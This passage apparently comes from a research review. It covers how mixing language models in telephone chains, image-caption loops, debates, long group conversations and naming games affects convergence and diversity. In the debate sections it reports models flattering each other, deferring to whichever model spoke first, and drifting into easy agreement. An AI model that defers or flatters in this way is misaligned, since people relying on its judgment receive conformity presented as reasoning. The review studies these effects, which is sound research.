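If two articles start 10 units apart and retelling moves each by 3 units, they must end at least 4 units apart. If each moves 5 units, they may meet or end up as far as 20 units apart. Staying close to the source therefore guarantees that different texts remain different, while heavy distortion may bring them together or push them further apart. A mixed chain that distorts texts more than its members do alone loses this guarantee, and only a comparison between chains can show whether it produces more variety.

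### Loops between pictures and words

Loops that alternate an image generator with an image describer contain two kinds of model, and researchers have found that some converge and others don't. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o describe a photograph, had DALL-E 3 draw a picture from the description, and repeated this until each loop contained 40 images. They ran 60 loops from photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. A picture of a child with a frisbee on a beach turned into a cosmic scene with robed figures under a mandala.

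By the last image, only 40 per cent of the loops still showed the kind of object they had started with. Yet images from different loops were no more alike at the end than at the beginning, and neither were their descriptions. Most loops stayed on one kind of scene for a while. One produced churches from the eighteenth step to the thirty-first, turned briefly to a more futuristic style, and then went back to churches.

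The toilet photographs show how a similarity score can miss the loss of a picture's subject. These loops had the most stable images, but a toilet appeared in only about half of them, because the models tended to keep the bathroom and leave out the toilet. Scores that measure a text's topic or tone could miss the loss of a moral claim in the same way.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau linked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL in a loop with LLaVA, a model that describes images. One starting prompt, reported in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), was about somebody alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), the loops soon converged, whatever the prompt, on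 a narrow set of familiar themes such as moody cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes.

The number of steps may explain part of the disagreement. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in longer runs the images became consistent after around 100 rounds, while Conde and colleagues stopped at 40. The models also differed, so longer runs of GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 might still never converge. Hintze's group ran some loops for up to 1,000 rounds, and the images sometimes jumped to another generic theme several hundred rounds after settling on one. This resembles the chain with two languages, which can stay with one language for a long time and then switch. The loops had several end points, which had little to do with the prompts.

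Hintze's group found the same pattern with four image generators and four describers. He attributes much of it to the training data, since the models learned from millions of pictures of things people like to photograph. The group tried different pairs of models, which is not the same as switching generators within one loop. Still, if several generators tend to produce the same lighthouses and palaces, alternating between them would not steer the loop away from those subjects. Conde and colleagues expect that using different models within a loop would make it more likely to move away from the original content, but they did not test this.

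A third experiment suggests how two models with different jobs can produce a bias together. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) passed photographs of people through a describer and then a generator. After a single round, the new images tended to show younger people, and those that began from photographs of emotions also tended to show more women. Most descriptions used "person" or "they" and seldom mentioned age, so the generator had to supply gender and age itself. A second generator with other defaults would change who appears in the pictures but would not restore the missing information. The measurements need some caution because a model from the same family as the describer judged the age and gender of the people in the images.

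### Certainty and disagreement in a newer model

The results from mixed telephone games are early, since the games used models from 2023 and 2024 with seven to nine billion parameters. Newer models can still converge strongly when they aren't mixed with other models. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100-step chains of Gemini 3.0 Flash in which each copy received a text and passed on its important parts. The chains started from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the extremes shrank from 4.81 to 0.60, and all ten versions ended near 4.4. If the relation between starting and final scores is roughly linear, the convergence has a strength of about 0.9 on the measure used by Perez and colleagues.

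Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested a balanced text that presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data, concerning the benefits of wide access, the risks of misuse, and public trust. After 100 steps, an average of only 0.91 of the three views remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100 to 59 per cent. Advocacy increased only slightly. The larger change was that views held by people became parts of an impersonal framework. The count of surviving views relies on keywords, so it may miss some that the model had reworded, and an instruction to pass on the important parts encourages cuts. Even so, this test comes closer to measuring moral discussion than a score for length or reading difficulty does.

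A different model in such a chain could help by preserving who disagrees with whom, but only if it joined before that information was lost. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a news article with 26 marked details shrank from 195 words to about 50 and kept roughly nine of the details. When they then asked Gemini to present the result to a human reader, it recovered almost none of the missing details. Another model joining at that point would have had the same 50 or so words to work from.

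## Debates between different models on moral and policy questions

Two different models might keep more of their differences in a debate, where each sees the whole conversation, answers an opponent and has a position to defend, than in a telephone game, where each sees one text and rewrites it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Two models usually ended up closer together after debating each other than after each debated a copy of itself, and one model in the pair often moved much further than the other.

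The topics include both plainly moral ones, such as the death penalty, animal testing and medical aid in dying, and ones that are not, such as Pokémon GO and New Year's resolutions. In the system prompt, one participant was assigned a belief in the case for a proposal and the other a belief in the case against. The conversation opened with a neutral remark. The mixed debates involved seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano.

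### Where a model ends up when it debates itself

Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so the remaining differences reflected how a model argued more than what it was arguing about. A model's self-play basin is the region where its final turns fall when it debates itself on all the topics. The models' paths started together and separated over the 20 turns. Each model reached a region similar to its earlier one when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with new random seeds, and the paths still separated when neither participant had a side to defend.

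The basins are broad, however, and one of the statistics makes them look more distinct than they are. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's final turns and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own final turns. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they take scores above 1 as evidence of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points is the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two models whose final turns had the same distribution would score 2. The silhouette score is a better guide. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie nearer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the final turns by model gave a silhouette score of 0.07, which is a weak pattern but unlikely to be chance.

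In self-play, debates on different topics became more alike between the first turn and the last for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but less alike for the other four models and for Claude Opus 4.5, which took part only in shorter self-play debates.

### Four measures of influence

To see what a partner changes, Ko and Geiping compare final turns on the same topic. Let s_A be the position of model A's final turn when it debates itself, and m_A its position when it debates model B. They define:

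contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

partnerward pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A

off-axis drift of A = |(m_A − s_A) − pull on A × (s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|

Contraction is the share of the gap between the two models that disappears when they debate each other. Partnerward pull is how far a model moves along the straight line from its own usual ending to its partner's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is the whole distance. Off-axis drift is movement in any other direction.

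For example, suppose A ends at the point (0, 0) in self-play and B ends at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (2, 6) and B at (5, 2). The distance between them falls from 10 to 5, so contraction is 50 per cent. The pull on A is 0.2 and the pull on B is 0.5, so A's dominance is 0.3. A's off-axis drift is 0.6 and B's is 0.2.

Contraction averaged 23.6 per cent across 17 pairings. It ranged from −1.3 per cent for Grok and Gemini Flash to 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, two models from the same company. Ko and Geiping estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, resampling the topics 2,000 times. The 95 per cent intervals were entirely above zero for 13 pairings, and three of the other four involved Grok. With a different embedding model, contraction for Grok and Gemini Flash was −13 per cent and its interval was entirely below zero, so these two may have ended further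 apart than when each debated itself.

Part of the contraction may occur simply because the last two turns of one debate respond to each other, unlike the last turns of two separate debates. Contraction also measures diversity only within a pair, not between separate debates.

### Which models moved their partners

The average pull ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku, which moved about a quarter of the way toward its partners' usual endings, to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano, which moved about two-thirds of the way. GPT-4.1 nano's figure is based on a single partner, GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 nano would respond to other models.

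The table gives a selection of the pairings.

| Pair | Contraction | More influential model | Dominance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.51) |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.43) |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Claude Haiku | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.60) |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32.2% | Claude Haiku | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) |
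| Qwen and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | Unclear | 0.04 for Haiku (−0.09 to 0.18) |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Claude Haiku | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.64) |
| Grok and Claude Haiku | 2.3% | Claude Haiku | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.40) |

Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominates all its partners, but the interval for its debates with Qwen includes zero. The intervals for three other pairings also include zero: Nemotron with Gemini Flash, Grok with GPT-4o mini, and Grok with Nemotron. Qwen's record is nearly as strong as Haiku's, since it dominated GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash, Nemotron and Grok. Its pairing with Grok appears twice in the results, and Qwen came out ahead both times.

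Chance variation between debates can look like influence in the pull measure, and the intervals don't capture this weakness. Suppose that A's debates usually end near (0, 0) and B's near (4, 0), but the one self-play debate that serves as A's baseline ended at (0, 3). If A then ends at (0, 0) against B, without any influence from B, the formula gives a pull of 9/25, or 0.36, because returning from the baseline to A's usual position is partly a move toward B. The same happens if the baseline is at (0, −3). In 384 dimensions, a baseline can be off to one side in many ways, so models whose endings vary a lot between runs will tend to look easy to move.

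This problem is unlikely to explain Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini. Across topics, the variance of Haiku's self-play endings was about four times that of Gemini Flash's and twice that of GPT-4o mini's. If repeated runs on one topic vary in a similar way, the distortion would make Haiku look easier to move than these partners, but it looked harder to move. GPT-4.1 nano's endings had the highest variance of the seven models, so its high figure is more doubtful.

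Most of the off-axis drift in mixed debates is no larger than a model's ordinary variation between topics, so it doesn't show that these debates often arrive somewhere new. The drift averaged 0.82. For this measure, Ko and Geiping did calculate a baseline. They replaced each mixed ending with the same model's self-play ending on another topic and got an average of 0.75. The excess over this baseline was largest for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, and close to zero for Grok, Nemotron and Haiku.

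### Habits and positions

Ko and Geiping also had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score the messages for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (comments on the conversation itself). On a scale from 0 to 1, Haiku's self-play debates averaged 0.33 for meta-commentary, and Qwen's, the next highest, averaged 0.12. Models that debated Haiku scored about 0.15 higher on meta-commentary than in self-play. Similarly, Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini raised their partners' flattery scores by 0.08 to 0.12.

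In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku said that it and Gemini Flash Lite had stopped debating and started solving problems together, and asked whether they had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite agreed with this warning about easy agreement, calling it a "critical metacognitive insight". In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up mostly thanking each other.

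Such endings were common. From the first three turns to the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttal in the messages fell from 16 to 6 per cent. The models also hedged less.

The models' self-reported positions followed a less regular pattern. After every turn, each model rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutrality whichever side they had started on. In some pairings, GPT started out opposed and became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

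Grok may have held steady more because of its prior leaning than because of its role. When Ko and Geiping removed the roles and let each model discuss the topics with itself, Grok still settled on a fairly supportive position, while Haiku settled slightly below the midpoint. Grok's average pull was 0.52, nearly twice Haiku's, and its messages could come to resemble its opponent's in style while the two still disagreed.

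A mixed debate can also end outside the range of its opening positions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports this for some families of models. It cannot happen in the standard mathematical models of opinion change, or in a chain whose members blend habit and input in fixed proportions, because averaging keeps opinions within the starting range. It may happen in debates between language models because the position a prompt gives a model is not the model's prior. If two models both argue against a policy that their training inclines them to favour, talking to each other could lead them to support it, even though neither did so at the start.

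### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Ko and Geiping measured how models' arguments changed, but the debates didn't have to end in a decision. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked models to decide who was to blame in 1,000 personal conflicts from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where people describe something they did and others judge it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the stories on which human commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or say that the story left out something essential.

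In the first set of debates, two models gave their verdicts and reasons independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and both answered again, for up to four rounds. The pairs were drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Pairs agreed immediately on about half to two-thirds of the dilemmas. The table shows the share of all 1,000 dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict.

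| Pair | Changed verdict | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

A model could change its verdict only after a disagreement, so these figures understate the contrast. GPT and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT in six. Final verdicts in debates with GPT came to resemble GPT's own. GPT cleared the writer and blamed the other party about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude and Gemini started with that verdict in only a little over half of the dilemmas. As in the simulations of learners with unequal biases, the participant that responded least to others had the most influence on the result.

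In the second set of debates, the models spoke in turn, and GPT's behaviour reversed. When Claude spoke first, GPT agreed with it in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the two models judged independently. When GPT spoke first, Claude read its verdict and agreed only 40 per cent of the time, less often than when they judged independently. Gemini followed whichever model spoke before it about 90 per cent of the time.

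Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model to all these debates to separate two tendencies. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, and conformity is its tendency to choose verdicts that others have already given. They express both as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Following a verdict given earlier in the same round |
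|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

An odds ratio of 9.2 would raise GPT's probability of giving a verdict from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. GPT was thus the most conformist model before it had committed itself to a verdict and the most stubborn afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested separately, was as stubborn as GPT but tended to avoid a verdict that another model had just given. No single ranking of models by influence would predict both kinds of debate.

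### Better reasons or deference

GPT was much more likely to agree with Claude if it read Claude's reasons before giving its own verdict. When GPT had already answered, reading Claude's reasons changed its verdict in about 9 per cent of their disagreements. When Claude spoke first, immediate agreement rose from 66 to nearly 90 per cent, which implies that about 70 per cent of the expected disagreements disappeared. Claude's reasons were presumably about as good in both cases, so at least one of GPT's responses must have depended on something other than the reasons, either deference to the first speaker or attachment to its own earlier answer.

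Sachdeva and van Nuenen found some evidence that the models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They then measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across both. In debates between Claude and GPT that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap rose from 0.35 to 0.45. In debates that never reached agreement, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal liberty and direct communication, and GPT most often adopted empathy.

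This fits both persuasion and deference. Models that gave the same verdict tended to cite similar values, so a model that switched just to agree would probably also adopt the reasons that usually go with its new verdict. An experiment could try to separate the two explanations by showing a model only its opponent's verdict in some debates and only the reasons in others. If the verdict alone influenced the model as much as the full argument did, the argument would have contributed little.

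One of the published debates looks more like deference. It was about a man who didn't want to spend his savings on a trip to Disneyland and whose girlfriend considered his refusal a dealbreaker. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT said neither was at fault. In the third round, Gemini accepted that the girlfriend was entitled to her priorities but decided both were to blame. In the fourth, it said it was "reverting" to the view that neither was at fault, though it had not held that view before. Claude and GPT had mostly repeated the same argument in each round.

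Gemini's first verdicts were also unstable. When it judged the dilemmas alone, with no mention of a debate, it blamed both parties about a quarter of the time. In the first round of a debate, before it had seen any opponent's answer, it blamed both only about 7 per cent of the time. Because its verdicts depended this much on the wording of the task, they may have been easy to change.

Instructions also affected how often the models agreed. The original prompt ranked reaching the correct verdict above reaching consensus. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave the two equal importance, all three models changed their verdicts more often. They write that consensus did not increase, but in their figures the share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent for GPT and Gemini and from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent for Claude and GPT. It rose slightly for Claude and Gemini. When the models were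 told to prioritise convincing their opponent, all three pairs failed to agree more often.

The procedure can matter even more than the instructions. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents represented different stakeholders in an ethical dilemma. When they debated a fixed list of actions for three rounds, they all agreed in 6 per cent of cases. When they commented on a combined proposal, they never all agreed, because each wanted a different change. When a final version included their changes and they could only accept or reject it, all three accepted in 95 per cent of cases. The final proposal addressed nearly every objection, so the agreement had some substance, but the agreement rate alone would have suggested that the agents' moral views had converged. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) argues for checking whether evidence, uncertainty and legitimate disagreement remain after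 deliberation.

### Different models for different values

Mixing models can preserve disagreement that copies of one model would lose. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) simulated policy discussions in which each participant represented a different set of values. Using a different model for each participant, rather than the same one, greatly reduced artificial consensus in both scenarios tested. The models were small, with about eight billion parameters. Earlier tests on questions with correct answers had not found that mixed groups converged less, so the effect may be specific to questions of value.

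This result is compatible with Ko and Geiping's because the two studies made different comparisons. Ko and Geiping compared two models debating each other with each model debating copies of itself, and found that debating each other usually brought the two models closer. *Preserving Disagreement* compared a mixed group with a group of copies. Two models can become more alike by talking to each other and still differ more than two copies of either would. A mixed panel may therefore be better than a panel of copies for somebody who wants several moral perspectives. Separate answers from each model, collected before any discussion, may be better than both.

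## Groups of different models in long conversations and naming games

Mixing models preserved some disagreement in short policy discussions, but it had no measurable benefit when three models talked freely for 200 rounds. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) set up groups of three models with no topic, task or roles. In each round the models spoke in random order and could reply to one another. Each saw the recent conversation and older passages retrieved from its stored history. Most groups had three copies of one model. The mixed group, which Kong and colleagues ran three times, had one copy each of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

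### How far a conversation moves

Kong and colleagues cut each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and turned the text of each block into an embedding. If e_t is the embedding of block t, their two main measures are:

diversity within a conversation = 1 − cos(e_t, e_1)

diversity between conversations = average of 1 − cos(e_t, e′_t) over all pairs

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and e′_t is the same block of another conversation. The first measure is the distance from the conversation's own beginning. These conversations had no text to preserve, so the first ten rounds already consisted of what the models say by default, and a small distance means that the models never moved far from it. In a telephone game, a small distance would mean that the models had preserved the text.

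Single-model groups stayed close to where they started in 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds each. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 away from the first ten, although the models kept adding new words. Topics also narrowed in a separate analysis based on word counts, from the equivalent of 2.4 topics per block early on to 1.6 at the end. In another test, people discussing six topics on Reddit moved 0.14 further from their starting points than models continuing the same discussions, or 0.13 further after adjusting for the number of people taking part.

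### The mixed group

Kong and colleagues compared the late stages of the three mixed conversations with those of nine single-model conversations, three for each model in the mix.

| Group | Late-stage diversity | Mixed group minus this group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.405 | −0.156 (−0.202 to −0.113) |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.346 | −0.097 (−0.165 to −0.034) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.219 | 0.030 (−0.026 to 0.074) |
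| Mixed | 0.249 | |

The three single-model groups averaged 0.323, so the mixed group was less diverse than their average and close to the least diverse of the three.

Kong and colleagues don't specify which of their two measures these scores use, but the size of the scores suggests that they measure diversity between conversations. Their temperature experiments imply that, at the usual temperature, Phi-4 groups had an average diversity of about 0.17 within conversations and 0.36 between them.

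If so, the intervals are probably too narrow. Three conversations give only three pairs, and each conversation belongs to two of them. Kong and colleagues found that this measure has a typical standard error of 0.066 for a single block with three conversations, and 0.033 with six. The difference between two groups with three conversations each would then have a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap between the mixed group and GPT-4-mini. Averaging several late blocks reduces the error only somewhat, because blocks from one conversation resemble each other. The results are therefore evidence against a large gain from mixing, but they don't establish that mixing reduced diversity.

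A regression on all the blocks gives similar results. Compared with single-model groups, mixing changed diversity within conversations by −0.011 (standard error 0.023) and diversity between conversations by −0.086 (standard error 0.036). Kong and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the single-model conversations in it don't strictly match the three models in the mix.

The comparison also misses one advantage of separate groups, because it measures how much Phi-4 conversations differ from each other but not how much they differ from DeepSeek-V3 conversations. Differences between models seem to last. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on short conversations to identify which of five models had produced a text, and it was still right 99 per cent of the time in the last 200 of 1,000 rounds. As with learners A and B, separate groups would keep these differences, while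 three identical mixed groups would each contain the same blend.

Neither measure can detect a lasting disagreement between the speakers, because each block's embedding combines everything the three models wrote. If Phi-4 defended one side of a moral question for 200 rounds and DeepSeek-V3 defended the other, every block would contain the same argument. The conversation would barely move from its starting point and would score low for diversity, even though neither model had changed its position. To detect the disagreement, Kong and colleagues would have had to compare the speakers with each other, as Ko and Geiping did when they measured how far each model shifted its partner.

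A high diversity score can also be misleading. Kong and colleagues tested 13 kinds of intervention, including mixing, and only one reliably increased diversity between conversations. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, to train a small Qwen model to move away from what the group had already written. The models ended up repeating nonsense, and because the nonsense differed from run to run, the conversations counted as diverse. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes word choice more random, increased the vocabulary of Phi-4 groups about 36-fold but reduced their diversity between conversations from 0.45 to 0.02.

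Every 30 rounds, Kong and colleagues added unrelated outside passages to the prompts of a GPT-4-mini group, which briefly changed the conversation but didn't redirect it. The passages were infrequent and the models didn't store them in memory, so this was a weaker intervention than the one in Perfors and Navarro's simulations, where outside observations reached every learner at every step.

Kong and colleagues also measured the direction of each model's drift, using a scale built from pairs of words and phrases such as "self-reliance" and "interdependence". GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 groups moved toward individualism, and DeepSeek-V3 groups moved toward collectivism. The mixed group contained all three models, so its movement on this scale could have shown whether opposite tendencies cancel out or one prevails, but the diversity scores don't measure direction. Such a scale also reflects the language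 of a conversation more than the values a model would defend if challenged.

The models in the mix were also fairly old. Kong and colleagues tested newer ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only in groups of copies of a single model, and those groups showed the same general pattern.

### Falling into repetition

Two different models can also get stuck on a single phrase. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, neither of which had been trained to follow instructions. Each model read the other's latest output and continued it with at most 50 tokens, or pieces of words. Each of the 50 conversations began with a single sentence, with ten sentences each taken from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a chatbot. Both models wrote once per turn, and 35 of the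 50 conversations became repetitive within 25 turns.

One of these conversations started with a remark about train stations at night. The models wrote about the atmosphere of stations, moved on to coffee shops, and eventually produced a list of sentences about liking to go to the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office and so on. Some of the 15 conversations that didn't become repetitive drifted off their subject, and a few suddenly turned into computer code or lists of numbers.

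The models came from different companies and had different training data, but both tend to continue a pattern once it has appeared. Kong and colleagues found a possible mechanism when they fed conversation transcripts to Llama-3-8B and examined its internals. Some components, called induction heads, detect what followed a word earlier in the text and make the same continuation more likely. In 61 per cent of 759 cases where a word recurred, the model's top prediction was the usual earlier continuation. If every model in a group has this tendency, replacing one with another won't necessarily break a loop.

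The figure of 35 out of 50 doesn't show whether mixing made repetition more or less common. That would require a comparison with conversations between each model and a copy of itself, starting from the same seeds. The similarity measures compare successive outputs within one conversation, so they don't show whether separate conversations became alike.

### Agreement by chance

Free conversation makes it hard to tell why a group converged, because every model brings its own style, knowledge and opinions. A naming game removes most of these. The version with several language models works as follows:

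1. Each of 24 agents, which are separate copies of language models, has a choice of three meaningless labels, such as "fmhja", "hdsad" and "vokhg", and a memory with room for the last 20 labels it has heard.
2. A computer picks one agent at random as the speaker and another as the listener.
3. The speaker looks at its memory and chooses a label.
4. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one if the memory is full. The speaker's memory stays the same.
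5. The computer picks a new pair, and the game continues until the group settles on one label or reaches 1,440 interactions.

The prompt says that both players are choosing a label for the same thing, but it doesn't ask them to agree or offer a reward for agreeing. The labels also appear in a new random order each time.

When all the agents are copies of one model and start with empty memories, they still come to agree on a label, which is chosen largely by chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains this with a simple mathematical model. Each agent has a probability of using each label. A speaker picks one label at random according to its probabilities, and the listener shifts its own probabilities a little toward that label. A label picked by chance early on therefore becomes more likely to be picked again. Tanaka shows that if speakers passed on their full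 probabilities instead, a group that started evenly divided would stay evenly divided. The group comes to agree because each speaker reduces its undecided state to a single label, which the listener then treats as evidence.

Chance loses its importance as the group grows. If speakers have a slight bias of strength h toward one of two labels, Tanaka's approximation for the probability that this label wins is

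P ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m × N × h / α))

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of labels in each message, and α is the share of the distance that a listener moves toward each message. As an illustration, take m = 1, α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, a bias that raises an undecided speaker's probability of using the label from 50 to only 50.25 per cent.

| Agents in the group | Probability that the favoured label wins |
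|---|---|
| 8 | 60% |
| 24 | 77% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 800 | over 99.9% |

Tanaka observed the same change in games where copies of GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat". Every group ended up agreeing on one word. That word varied between groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat" because of a preference too weak to decide a small group's choice.

### Stronger models prevail

Mixing different models in the game makes the outcome less random. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each group contained eight copies of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, for 24 in total.

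Before the game, Minegishi and colleagues gave each model its own label and filled the memories of all its copies with that label. The label the group finally adopted showed which model had the most influence.

Models from each of seven families played 108 three-way naming games: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. The largest Gemma model won 78 per cent of its games, compared with the third expected by chance. In two-model games with GPT-5, Claude, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, where agents remembered only six labels, the stronger model won 67 to 83 per cent. The weakest model still won 7 to 9 per cent of the three-way games in the Gemma and Qwen families, so a strong model makes its label more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it.

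These groups mixed models of different strength from one developer, which most people would not call diverse. Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of similar size from different families, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the games, close to what chance would produce. One such combination is too few to conclude that equally strong models always have equal influence. Still, the result suggests that a group of well-matched models would behave more like Tanaka's lottery, agreeing on a single label each time but not always on the same model's label.

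### Why strength becomes influence

Minegishi and colleagues attribute the advantage to how strongly a model favours whichever label is most common in its memory. They call this its assertion strength, w. For a choice between two labels, if a label fills a share m of the memory, the agent uses it with probability

x = m + w × m × (1 − m) × (2m − 1)

An agent with w = 0 uses each label as often as it occurs in memory, while a high w exaggerates the majority. Suppose that an agent's own label still fills 14 of its 20 places and a rival label fills the other six. With the values of w that Minegishi and colleagues estimated, the formula gives these probabilities that the agent will use its own label:

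| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 99% (w = 3.44) | 97% (w = 3.19) | 91% (w = 2.52) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94% (w = 2.91) | 83% (w = 1.55) | 72% (w = 0.22) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 95% (w = 3.01) | 86% (w = 1.92) | 77% (w = 0.80) |

The small Qwen 3.5 model already passes on the rival label more than a quarter of the time, while the large one almost always repeats its own label. Other agents therefore keep receiving the large model's label, which gradually fills their memories.

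A large model keeps using its label while that label is in the majority, then abandons it faster than a small model would, so it isn't simply stubborn. If the rival label filled 14 places instead, the large Qwen 3.5 model would use its original label only 6 per cent of the time, and the small one 28 per cent. In the games, even the winning model's agents picked up many of the other labels before the whole group settled. The influential learners in the simulations by Navarro and colleagues had strong priors of their own, whereas a model here has no reason to favour its label, and its influence comes from how consistently it follows its memory.

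The explanation has some weaknesses. Minegishi and colleagues estimated w from the same games whose outcomes it is meant to explain, so the match shows that the explanation is consistent but doesn't show that it can predict new games. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the method couldn't distinguish the large model from the medium one. The explanation also works poorly for games that a small model wins, because the large models start to promote the small model's label too once it has spread. Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that larger models have higher w because they are better at learning from examples in a prompt, perhaps through induction heads.

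Longer memories also favoured the stronger model in the Gemma and Qwen games. In two-model games, Qwen 2.5 32B beat the 14B version 56 per cent of the time when agents remembered six labels and 92 per cent when they remembered 40. Giving a mixed group more of its own history to read may therefore increase the strongest member's influence.

### From labels to opinions and prose

A naming game can show that a group can reach full agreement without any reason for it, and that some members can have more influence without being right. Tanaka concludes that agreement among language models is not, on its own, evidence of collective reasoning. If every model on a panel finds the landlord at fault in a deposit dispute, the models may have weighed the evidence or followed the first answer given.

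The games don't show that the strongest model's moral opinions will spread in the same way. A label exists only in an agent's memory, and nothing in the model favours its return once other labels have replaced it, whereas an opinion or writing style learned in training can come back whenever the model writes. In iterated learning terms, the label is like the starting text, and the trained opinion is part of the prior. Groups may therefore agree less completely on opinions than on labels, and their members may go back to their old views when the discussion ends.

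Labels also leave no room for compromise. An agent can't choose half of "fmhja", attach a condition to it or explain why it prefers it. In free text, a model that opposes the death penalty can concede that some crimes deserve severe punishment without changing its conclusion, and a story can combine one model's plot with another's tone. Minegishi and colleagues note that they didn't study free text. Influence in one setting also doesn't carry over directly to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners more than most models did in Ko and Geiping's debates, but it was the weakest of the three Claude models in the naming game, where its rivals were much stronger.

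The closest equivalent in moral discussion may be the choice of words. A group discussing one practice could settle on calling it "assisted suicide" or "medical aid in dying" simply because its members keep repeating that term. Unlike "fmhja", each of these terms already favours one side of the argument.

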